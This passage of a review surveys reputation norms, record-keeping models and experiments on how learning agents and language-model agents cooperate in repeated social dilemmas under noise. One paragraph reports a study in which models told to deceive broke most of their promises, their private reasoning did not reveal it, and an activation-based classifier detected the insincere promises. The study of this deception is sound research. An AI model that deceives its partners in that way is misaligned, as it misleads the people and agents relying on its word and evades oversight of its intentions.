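Hilbe and colleagues simulated each of the leading eight norms in a population of 90. A third of the players followed the norm, a third always helped and a third never helped. Players saw 90 percent of the interactions between others and misread 5 percent of the acts they saw. Reputations became random under the norm called stern judging, and under the one called judging, everyone came to think everyone else was bad. Four of the norms let a bad player earn a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player. Under these four, players who never helped were seen as good 31 to 50 percent of the time.

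Hilbe and colleagues then let 50 players copy whoever earned more, with b set to five times c. The table shows the three verdicts on which the norms differ and how common each norm was in the long run when it competed with unconditional cooperation and permanent defection.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Long-run share |
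|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50%, without cooperation |

Populations with L1 or L7 went through cycles in which unconditional cooperators replaced the players who used the norm, defectors replaced the cooperators, and the norm eventually returned. Only consistent standing competed successfully with the other strategies, but average cooperation still rarely exceeded 65 percent. A population that uses consistent standing always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors occur before it finishes. Even when everyone used it and saw every interaction, cooperation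 fell below 70 percent once the error rate passed 5 percent.

### Remedies for disagreement

Hilbe and colleagues suggest that players could share and discuss what they know to keep their opinions aligned. A market of AI agents could do this with a single registry that publishes one verdict on each agent. The verdicts could still be wrong, but agents would no longer punish one another for disagreeing. But everyone would have to accept the registry's verdicts, and whoever controlled it could damage any agent's reputation.

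When players don't share a verdict on who is good or bad, they can give one another numerical scores instead. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* studies players who do this and help anyone whose score is above a threshold. One misread act then lowers a good player's score, but not necessarily below the threshold. This works only if players' scores are usually high enough to stay above the threshold after an error.

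Forgiveness helps tit-for-tat recover from errors, but it helps reputation systems much less. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* considers donors who sometimes help bad recipients and observers who sometimes excuse bad acts. Neither kind of generosity restores full cooperation under the leading eight norms. An observer who excuses an act that others condemn creates another disagreement about the actor's reputation.

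A simpler norm may be more robust. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) shows that simple standing can be stable under private assessment but stern judging cannot. The poor result for simple standing in the table doesn't contradict this, because a norm that can resist defectors once nearly everyone uses it may still be unable to displace them.

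Missing some interactions may matter less than misreading them. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* models reputation on a continuous scale instead of as good or bad. In this model, missing some interactions mainly affects how quickly opinions settle. Cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost if reputations respond weakly to behaviour, or if players respond weakly to reputations.

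### Direct and indirect reciprocity compared

Suppose N players form random pairs each round, and each player can give up c so that its partner gains b. Players see their own partner's move correctly but misread moves in other pairs with probability ε. Under direct reciprocity, a player who refuses to help loses b only when it next meets the same partner, but under indirect reciprocity it can lose b in the next round, whoever its partner is.

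Misreading weakens this threat in two ways, because it hides some refusals and makes some helpers look like refusers. The next partner's help therefore depends on the player's behaviour only to the extent of 1 − 2ε. In a large population, indirect reciprocity can deter defection if

δ(1 − 2ε) ≥ c/b.

The next table gives the smallest δ that deters defection when b is five times c.

| Players | Direct reciprocity | Indirect, 5% misread | Indirect, 30% misread |
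|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0.962 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 1,001 | 0.996 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

With 1,001 players, direct reciprocity requires an expected 251 rounds and indirect reciprocity at most two, even if players misread 30 percent of what they see. Direct experience is the better choice only if the error rate exceeds (1 − c/b)/2, which is 40 percent here. If players misread their own partners as often as they misread others, direct experience is not the better choice at any error rate.

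These thresholds show when players have a reason to keep cooperating, but not whether cooperation can get started. Image scoring does badly among defectors because players who refuse to help defectors get bad records themselves. Suppose there are no errors, and image scorers judge others by their last act but still help one in five of those who refused. If image scorers make up 90 percent of the population and the rest always defect, the image scorers help each other 77 percent of the time. If they make up only 10 percent, that falls to 37 percent. Two tit-for-tat players, by contrast, would cooperate with each other however many defectors surrounded them.

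### How much does a record have to show?

A judgement under the leading eight depends on the recipient's reputation, which depends on how the recipient treated someone else, and so on. Few real records go back that far. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) studies how much cooperation simpler records can support. In its model, players come and go in a very large population, each sees only its partner's record, and records contain some errors. The analysis covers strict equilibria, in which any departure from the strategy makes a player worse off.

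If a record shows only a player's own past moves, a defection lowers that player's future payoff by the same amount whether its partner was a cooperator or a defector. With the standard payoffs, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator (T − R) and 1 point against a defector (P − S). If the future loss is more than 2 points, the player cooperates with everyone, including defectors. If it is less than 1, the player defects against everyone. If it is between 1 and 2, the player cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, which is the opposite of reciprocity.

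Reciprocity requires that a player gain less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. Clark and colleagues write these gains as g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P), and prove that permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium if g is at least l. This rules out cooperation with the standard payoffs, where g is 1 and l is 1/2, and in the donation game, where g and l are always equal.

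Having g below l is necessary but not sufficient. Clark and colleagues show that either g must also be below 1 or l must exceed g + g². This result assumes that partners never settle for an outcome when both would do better at another outcome that neither would want to depart from. When these conditions hold, cooperation can approach 100 percent as players stay longer and errors become rarer.

| T, R, P, S | g | l | Cooperation if records show only a player's own moves |
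|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | None |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 4, 3, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 1 | Nearly full |
| 5, 3, 1, −2 | 1 | 1.5 | None |
| 5, 3, 1, −4 | 1 | 2.5 | Nearly full |

In the last row, cooperation depends on "supercooperators", players who cooperate even with defectors. Their next recorded defection would give them a permanently bad record, so they are willing to lose 5 points to a defector to avoid it. As a result, fewer players end up with bad records, and the others meet fewer defectors they have to punish.

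A simpler strategy treats a record as good until it shows more than K defections. If K is too low, errors soon give almost everyone a bad record. If K is too high, players with clean records can safely defect for a long time. According to *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, even the best K sustains cooperation only if g is below l/(1 + l). In that case, when lives are long and errors rare, at most a fraction l/(1 + l) of the population cooperates. With g at 0.5 and l at 2.5, that limit is 71 percent.

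Adding the partner's move to the record removes these restrictions. Players start in good standing and lose it if their record ever shows a round in which one player defected and the other cooperated. Two players cooperate if both are in good standing and defect otherwise. A player who punishes a defector therefore has a mutual defection on its record, which does not count against it. As players' lives get longer and errors rarer, this rule can bring cooperation close to 100 percent in any prisoner's dilemma, if players apply it separately to several interleaved series of rounds, as in Ellison's method for anonymous strangers.

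Clark and colleagues compare the two kinds of record to online ratings. On eBay, users cannot see how a partner's earlier partners behaved, while on Airbnb they can look up the feedback those earlier partners received. For AI agents, the result suggests that a log should record both sides of each transaction, because a count of an agent's defections would not show which were justified.

An operator could also let agents decline to deal. If declining earns less than mutual cooperation, no agent is tempted to decline when facing a cooperator, so a record of an agent's own moves can safely leave out refusals. Agents can then punish a partner with a bad record by refusing to deal, without appearing to have cheated.

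Both kinds of record fail if one player can move before the other. A player with a bad record can then open with the move a good player would make. The partner's own record will show only the two moves, not the opener's standing, so the partner's best reply is the one it would give a good player. Where one agent has to pay before another delivers, the record therefore also needs to show each partner's standing at the time.

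### Do learning agents acquire these rules?

Early evidence was discouraging. In 2021, Anastassacos and colleagues gave Q-learners public reputation labels in a donation game. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), cooperation arose only after Anastassacos's team added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra "introspective" reward.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how indirectly reputation rewards helping. An agent's help changes what the recipient reports, which changes how later partners treat the agent, which in turn changes those partners' reputations. An ordinary learner receives only its total reward and has to infer which acts produced it.

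Their method calculates these effects instead. The agent observes the others and fits a model of how each one acts and what it reports. It then simulates a series of encounters to work out how a small change in its own behaviour would alter its total reward by changing everyone's reputations. LOLA tracks an agent's effect on what its partners learn, but the other agents here do not learn, so this method tracks the agent's effect on reputations.

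In the main test, the learner played a donation game with two other agents. Donors chose how much to give, and recipients reported a number that went on the donor's record. One agent always defected, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were both good, so the learner had to both help the second agent and give it good reports. The new method earned 99 percent of the full-cooperation benchmark. Four other learning methods, including one that adjusts rewards according to reputation, settled on behaviour that ignored reputations.

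When each pair met only once in each role, which made direct reciprocity impossible, the result fell to 79 percent. The learner still learned to adjust its help to the recipient's reputation, but it did not learn to report honestly or usefully, because it reported the same number about everyone.

In populations of 5 to 30, the learner earned 93 to 95 percent of the benchmark against partners who used stern judging. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of partner, it also learned to defect against partners in good standing to get the temptation payoff of 5. All of these experiments put one learner into a population that followed fixed rules. An agent can evidently learn to fit into an existing reputation system, but a population of such learners might not create one.

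Another approach uses reputation to control how much agents experiment. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues placed 40,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played its four neighbours. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation and defecting lowered it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Agents explored more when their reputation was lower than their neighbours' and less when it was higher. With a base rate of 2 percent, an agent's exploration rate could range from about 0.1 to 39 percent.

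Cooperation was higher than with a fixed exploration rate when agents with bad reputations explored more and agents with good reputations explored less. Agents with bad reputations tried cooperating more often and could recover, while those with good reputations defected by accident less often. The opposite pattern lowered cooperation. Cooperation rose further when agents with low reputations gained more from cooperating and agents with high reputations lost more from defecting.

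But much of the cooperation came from the reward, which was a weighted average of the game's payoff and the agent's own reputation. When reputation made up 10 percent of the reward, most agents defected. At 60 percent, about six in ten cooperated, and at 90 percent, nearly all did. Exploration based on reputation still helped cooperation when reputation did not count towards the reward, but high cooperation depended on rewarding agents directly for a good reputation.

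When choosing a move, the agents also knew only their own last move, not a neighbour's reputation. They could learn to protect their own reputations, but not to help good players and refuse bad ones.

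## Do language-model agents reciprocate with a fixed partner, and does noise stop them?

The reinforcement learners in earlier sections started with no knowledge of the game, and many needed thousands of games to learn to reciprocate at all. A language model has already learned from writing about trust, retaliation and the prisoner's dilemma, so it may reciprocate from its first game. The clearest test of whether it uses anything like tit-for-tat is still to pair it with a partner that defects and then cooperates again.

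### Retaliation and forgiveness

Early models varied widely in how they reciprocated. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games. In one test, GPT-4's partner defected once and then went back to cooperating. GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, whereas tit-for-tat would have retaliated once. When the researchers told GPT-4 that its partner sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again.

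In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had other models play 100-round games against opponents that defected at different rates. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 seldom retaliated when the opponent defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. None of these models resembled a tit-for-tat player, which defects about as often as its partner does.

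Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven tournaments, most of them against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and, in the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku. Each match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and strategies that scored well became more common. The Gemini models exploited cooperators and punished defectors. The OpenAI models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, where they did very badly. Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after either player had exploited the other.

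Most studies record how games turn out, but many strategies can produce the same sequence of moves. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) measured strategies more directly in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They described one previous round to a model, asked for its next move, and repeated each question 50 times. The prompt did not name the game and called the moves L and R. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In the first round, Gemini cooperated 41 times out of 50, and the other four models always cooperated.

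The next table shows how often each model cooperated after the other outcomes. The last two columns give the long-run payoffs these rates imply, calculated the same way as for the strategies in earlier sections.

| Model | After its partner exploited it | After it exploited its partner | After both defected | Points with its own kind, 1% slips | Points with a permanent defector, no slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
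| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.74 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 21 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 27 | about 50 | 2.94 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 49 | 28 | 2.96 | 0.57 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 50 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

Four of the five models retaliated as reliably as tit-for-tat, but none of them used tit-for-tat. After mutual defection, tit-for-tat keeps defecting, but every model except GPT-4o sometimes or always returned to cooperation. GPT-4o never cooperated again after any defection, so one accidental defection would leave two copies of it defecting almost permanently. Llama's strategy was close to generous tit-for-tat.

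Claude's strategy is called Forgiver, but after a slip, two copies of it take turns retaliating, just as two tit-for-tat players do. Forgiver ends mutual defection at once but cannot end alternating retaliation, so two copies spend half their rounds this way, however rare slips are.

A longer memory changed some of these responses. When the prompt described the last two rounds, GPT-5 would cooperate after its partner had exploited it if it had exploited the partner in the round before. This resembles contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player accepts retaliation for its own defection. Claude became less forgiving and defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

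Smaller models retaliated much less consistently. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in 30-round games. It compared each model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation with its rate after its partner had exploited it. For tit-for-tat, the difference is 100 percentage points.

| Model | Fall in cooperation after being exploited | Extra cooperation with generous opponents |
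|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93 points | 53 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14 | 7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 9 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −28 | −12 |

The last column compares opponents that sustain cooperation with opponents that extort, cooperating just often enough to make giving in worthwhile. Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more with the extortionists, and more after its partner had exploited it. Qwen's large drop would fit tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift or permanent retaliation equally well, since all three defect after being exploited.

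Jung and colleagues treat the mutual defection between reasoning models and extortionists as a failure to coordinate. Tit-for-tat would also have ended in mutual defection, because the extortionists open with defection and never cooperate after both players defect. Only a player who keeps cooperating despite their defections can get them to cooperate.

### Do models respond to the value of future rounds?

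Tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only if the game is likely enough to continue, so a model that understands reciprocity should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. When Pal and colleagues lowered the continuation probability δ from 0.99 to 0.5, Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less. Claude used Forgiver at every δ, even 0.5, where an opponent does better by defecting.

They also raised a player's gain from defecting in steps, from zero to the value of mutual cooperation. Most of the models cooperated less as the gain rose, though not always steadily. Claude again stayed with Forgiver until the final step, then switched to tit-for-tat. At that step, mutual defection earned players as much as mutual cooperation, so they had nothing to gain from reciprocity.

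When Pal and colleagues had the models play games of exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The others cooperated to the end, although defecting in a known last round has a higher payoff whatever the partner does. No model reasoned backwards from the last round to defect earlier. This makes the models better partners than theory predicts, but their cooperation does not depend on the threat of retaliation in the way the theory of tit-for-tat assumes.

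Jung and colleagues found an example of the opposite problem in Qwen's written reasoning. Qwen let p be the chance that its partner would cooperate, and calculated that cooperating was worth 3p points and defecting 4p + 1. Defecting is worth more for any p, so Qwen defected. The calculation ignores how Qwen's move affects the partner's next one, a mistake that independent learners also make.

Qwen did better when the prompt pointed out that the best move for one round might not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B.

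Instructions could also stop models from cooperating. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting always or almost always, while GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated after mutual cooperation. An owner might well give an agent this instruction without wanting it to defect, because steady cooperation earns the most points in a long game with a reciprocating partner. Adding "Think about fair outcomes" instead made all five models use strategies like Forgiver.

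### Noise in strategies that models write

The largest noise test used programs that models had written in advance. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment by Richard Willis and colleagues with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model described 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in words, then turned them into code. The programs played one another for 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In the noisy version, each move had a 10 percent chance of being flipped.

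The scores then determined which type spread in a simulated population of twelve agents. For each match, an agent drew a program at random from those of its type. The simulation used a Moran process, in which agents with higher scores are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another agent. It ran until only one type was left. If scores made no difference, each type would take over with a probability equal to its starting share.

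The table shows how often the population ended up all aggressive, in 500 runs per condition with the default prompt. Balanced populations started with four agents of each type, and mostly aggressive ones started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents.

| Model | Balanced, no noise | Balanced, 10% noise | Mostly aggressive, no noise | Mostly aggressive, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
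| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If scores made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Claude's payoffs without noise show why aggression usually failed. Its cooperative programs averaged 2.98 points a round with each other and 1.89 against aggressive ones, while aggressive programs averaged 1.00 with each other. In the mostly aggressive population, a cooperative agent therefore initially averaged about 2.19 points and an aggressive one about 1.32.

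Noise removed most of this advantage. Claude's mostly aggressive populations ended up all aggressive in 60 percent of runs, compared with the 67 percent expected if scores made no difference, so selection barely favoured the other types. In balanced populations, selection still worked against aggression, but less strongly for every model.

A 10 percent error rate is severe enough that even generous tit-for-tat loses much of its cooperation. The experiment did not test lower rates, so it does not show how quickly the advantage disappears as errors become more common.

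The results also depended on how the model was prompted to write its strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar used two other prompts, one that disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation and one that had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategies. Noise increased the share of all-aggressive outcomes for all twelve combinations of model and prompt, in both kinds of population. In the mostly aggressive populations with noise, that share exceeded 67 percent for three combinations according to the results table, but for two according to the paper's text. The highest share was 77 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised game.

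After rewriting, balanced populations of Claude's strategies ended up all cooperative in 39 percent of runs without noise and 41 percent with it. This makes the rewritten strategies look resistant to noise, but the cooperative programs had less of an advantage to lose, because rewriting had raised the aggressive programs' payoffs to between 2.43 and 2.82 points, close to those of the cooperative ones. Even without noise, mostly aggressive populations ended up all aggressive in 59 percent of runs.

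It is unclear whether newer models handle noise better. In balanced populations, noise reduced all-cooperative outcomes by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 13 points for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original experiment, averaged over the three prompts. The difference between the two models is not statistically significant. In mostly aggressive populations, the older model handled noise better. With its default strategies, noise raised all-aggressive outcomes only from 36 to 41 percent.

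Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set of strategies for each model and prompt, so another set might give different results. Each model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so its tendency to cooperate is hard to separate from its programming skill. A fixed program also cannot revise its strategy after an unexpected defection, whereas a model choosing each move could.

### When agents can talk about their mistakes

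Models that choose their own moves can fall into the same cycles as tit-for-tat. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma-3-12B played 30-round games in which 10 percent of moves were flipped. The prompt included a warning that either player might occasionally make an unintended move. In some games, the agents could send each other a one-sentence message every round.

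In one game without messages, two agents with no special instructions cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. They then retaliated at different times, one returning to cooperation just as the other defected. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. The first defection was deliberate, but an accidental one could have started the same cycle.

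In a similar game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting that round but hoped they could both cooperate afterwards, and both did in round 18. Across all the games, messages made such agents more likely to return to cooperation after mutual defection, raising the chance from 9 to 22 percent. Their moves also came to resemble more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat.

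An apology helps only if the partner can believe it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told some agents to deceive their opponents for their own benefit. These agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, whereas agents without special instructions broke 1.1 percent. The deceivers' private written reasoning did not reveal which promises they intended to keep. A classifier using the model's internal activations could identify those promises, though it had only 25 sincere examples to learn from. A partner would not normally have access to the activations.

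In the two-player game, partners could punish a deceiver by defecting in return. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, deceivers sometimes took over if agents were silent but died out if agents could talk. In a game where four agents shared a resource, nobody could withhold the benefits from just one member. A lone deceiver among three well-meaning agents in that game earned 7.13 points a round when agents could send messages and 3.76 when they couldn't.

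Even with messages, most agents recovered slowly, and agents told to be benevolent intended to cooperate in only 33 percent of rounds. One reason may be that the prompt gave only a 70 percent chance of another round, though every game lasted 30 rounds. With that chance and a 10 percent error rate, deliberately defecting against a tit-for-tat partner gains 1.9 points immediately and loses about 1.7 later. Tit-for-tat would therefore not deter a player who believed the prompt and knew the error rate.

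### When agents lose part of the record

Language models usually know about earlier rounds only because the prompt includes them, so researchers can shorten or edit an agent's memory during a game. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, and two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model played 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers deleted the opponent's defections from the record, kept only the last three or seven rounds, or left the record unchanged.

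| Change to the record | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Opponent's defections deleted | 26.9% | 21.9% |
| Last three rounds kept | 24.9% | 20.5% |
| Last seven rounds kept | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that losing memory does not restore cooperation and can make its collapse worse. The table supports the first conclusion but not the second, because cooperation fell by about the same amount when nothing had changed. The averages also include agents that had never received a record. Among agents that had received one, cooperation fell by 10 percentage points when the record was intact and by 4 to 9 points when the researchers altered it.

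A shorter record should not matter much against this opponent, since the last three rounds contain only defections and tit-for-tat needs only one round. Memory loss would hurt a strategy that depends on older events, such as cumulative reciprocity, more. It would also do more harm to an agent that forgot that its partner was responding to the agent's own earlier defection. The experiment could not test either case, or forgiveness, because the opponent never went back to cooperating.

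The paper also reports a retaliation rate of 92 percent. Its calculation separates rounds after cooperation from rounds after defection. Since the opponent never cooperated, the figure must describe how often agents defected after their own defections. The first two rounds provide better evidence of retaliation. All agents with a complete record cooperated in the first round, but only 4 percent did in the second.

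Some agents also wrote reflections on the game, and these stayed in their prompts when the record changed. Cooperation fell by 8.3 percentage points among these agents, compared with 2.7 among agents that wrote no reflections. Since the same difference appeared when the record was intact, the reflections may simply have reinforced a decision to defect. An operator who corrects a mistaken log may therefore also need to remove any conclusions the agent drew from it.

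### How far to trust these results

Details that should not affect the game can change how models play it. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten-round games, changing one detail of the prompt at a time. For example, they wrote the instruction to be strategic and maximise payoff as prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. They also presented the game in neutral terms, as a moral question or as a matter of risk, and recorded earlier rounds in a table or as a story.

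The next table shows the largest change in cooperation from each kind of variation, in percentage points. Brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Presentation of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | (9.0) | 8.8 |
| Format of the record | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

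When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98 percent of moves if the description was in prose and 23 percent if it was a bulleted list. Against fixed opponents such as tit-for-tat, the same change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points. Reciprocity may explain the difference, because an extra defection by one copy can provoke the other to retaliate. The format also had a larger effect between copies than against fixed opponents for Claude and Gemini, but a smaller one for DeepSeek.

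These differences are larger than most differences between models in other studies. Results from a single prompt therefore cannot show that a model is forgiving or that one company's models cooperate more than another's. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should vary such details before drawing conclusions, and should test more widely for more ambitious claims.

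Pal and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B used a form of generous tit-for-tat when the prompt mentioned "several rounds", but switched to permanent retaliation when the prompt gave a probability that the game would end or told it to "Play like a pro". If 1 percent of moves were slips, two players using that form of generous tit-for-tat would average 2.96 points, while two using permanent retaliation would average 1.04.

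Models may also cooperate because they recognise the game. Most of these studies use Axelrod's payoffs, and many call the moves C and D, labels that appear throughout the literature on tit-for-tat. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation cannot explain their results, because models adapted to different opponents and to different chances of the game ending. But a model can recognise the game and still adapt to its details.

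Zúñiga Bolívar's disguised game gives some idea of how much recognizing the prisoner's dilemma matters. In mostly aggressive populations without noise, the disguise raised all-aggressive outcomes from 12 to 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 24 to 65 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 36 to 60 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 22 to 46 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. Some of the increase may come from translating a strategy for trade negotiations back into one for the prisoner's dilemma. Still, models in real negotiations will face the disguised version far more often than the textbook one.

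Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini are among the most recent models in these studies, and their developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-4o never forgave a defection, while GPT-5 usually re-established cooperation, which suggests that results for one version may not hold for the next.

Short games hide the differences between models that matter most under noise. When Pal and colleagues told the five models that a game would last at least ten rounds, every pair cooperated in all ten. But if the models played by the strategies that Pal and colleagues inferred, and 1 percent of moves were slips, two copies of GPT-4o would defect in nearly every round, while two copies of Llama would cooperate in most. Most ten-round games at that error rate contain no slip, so researchers need much longer games or a partner that defects on purpose to see the difference.

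## Does language-model cooperation survive a change of partners?

In most of the previous section's experiments, when a model defected, the partner it had cheated could retaliate. When partners change every round, retaliation has to come from other agents, which have only the defector's record to go on. Language models can read such a record without being trained to, but in the most direct comparison so far, changing partners still cut their cooperation by almost half.

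### The same models with fixed and changing partners

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games. There were four:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or contribute it. Contributions grow by half and all three share them equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
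- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, both earn it. Otherwise the lower number counts for both, and the player who named it gains 2 points while the other loses 2. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both name 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if the money is invested and shared, but a partner who keeps everything earns 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

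In the repeated versions, δ was 0.8 and models received records of the last three rounds. With changing partners, agents kept labels such as "Agent #10", so they were not anonymous. A short record showed a partner's recent games, while a fuller one also showed the earlier games of that partner's past opponents, of those opponents' past opponents, and so on.

The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation.

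| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fixed partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
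| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With these payoffs, each cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma adds one point to the pair's total, so the scores for that game are also cooperation rates. Cooperation fell from 77 percent with a fixed partner to 41 percent with changing partners and a short record. In the traveller's dilemma, models with changing partners did no better than in a single game.

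In theory, cooperation need not drop when partners change. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium with changing partners as well as with a fixed one, and that δ = 0.8 and three rounds of history are enough to make it one in these games.

Some of the loss of cooperation occurred in the first round, before there were any records to read. In that round, when partners changed, every model except the two versions of Gemini contributed nothing in the public goods game at least half the time, and undercut its partner in the traveller's dilemma at least half the time. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often did the same in the first round with a fixed partner.

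### Why seeing a partner's record did not help more

With changing partners, the models punished defection, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had defected in the last round. But they did little to reward cooperation, and cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

This comparison may understate how much a partner's good record mattered to the models. Partners lacked a record only in the first round, before anyone had seen a defection. By later rounds, a model might have lost points to other agents, and a partner who had just cooperated might have defected two rounds earlier. The models may therefore have come to distrust the whole group. Their written reasoning fits this explanation: 58 percent of it mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other arrangement.

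Players have no reason to cooperate if their partners don't reward it. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating loses a player 1 point, and a partner's cooperation gains them 2. If partners respond only to a player's last move, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by at least 1/(0.8 × 2), or 62.5 percentage points. Since the models cooperated with recent defectors up to 20 percent of the time, they might have had to cooperate with recent cooperators more than 80 percent of the time. The same threshold applies with a fixed partner, so the incentive to cooperate weakened because the models responded differently to strangers, not because of the rules.

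The average score was lower with the fuller record, although in theory it should help by letting a player distinguish an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. About two thirds of the difference came from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ and the length of the record in the prisoner's dilemma, and the fuller record did better in two of the five settings. The results show that the extra information did not help, but they don't establish that it reliably did harm.

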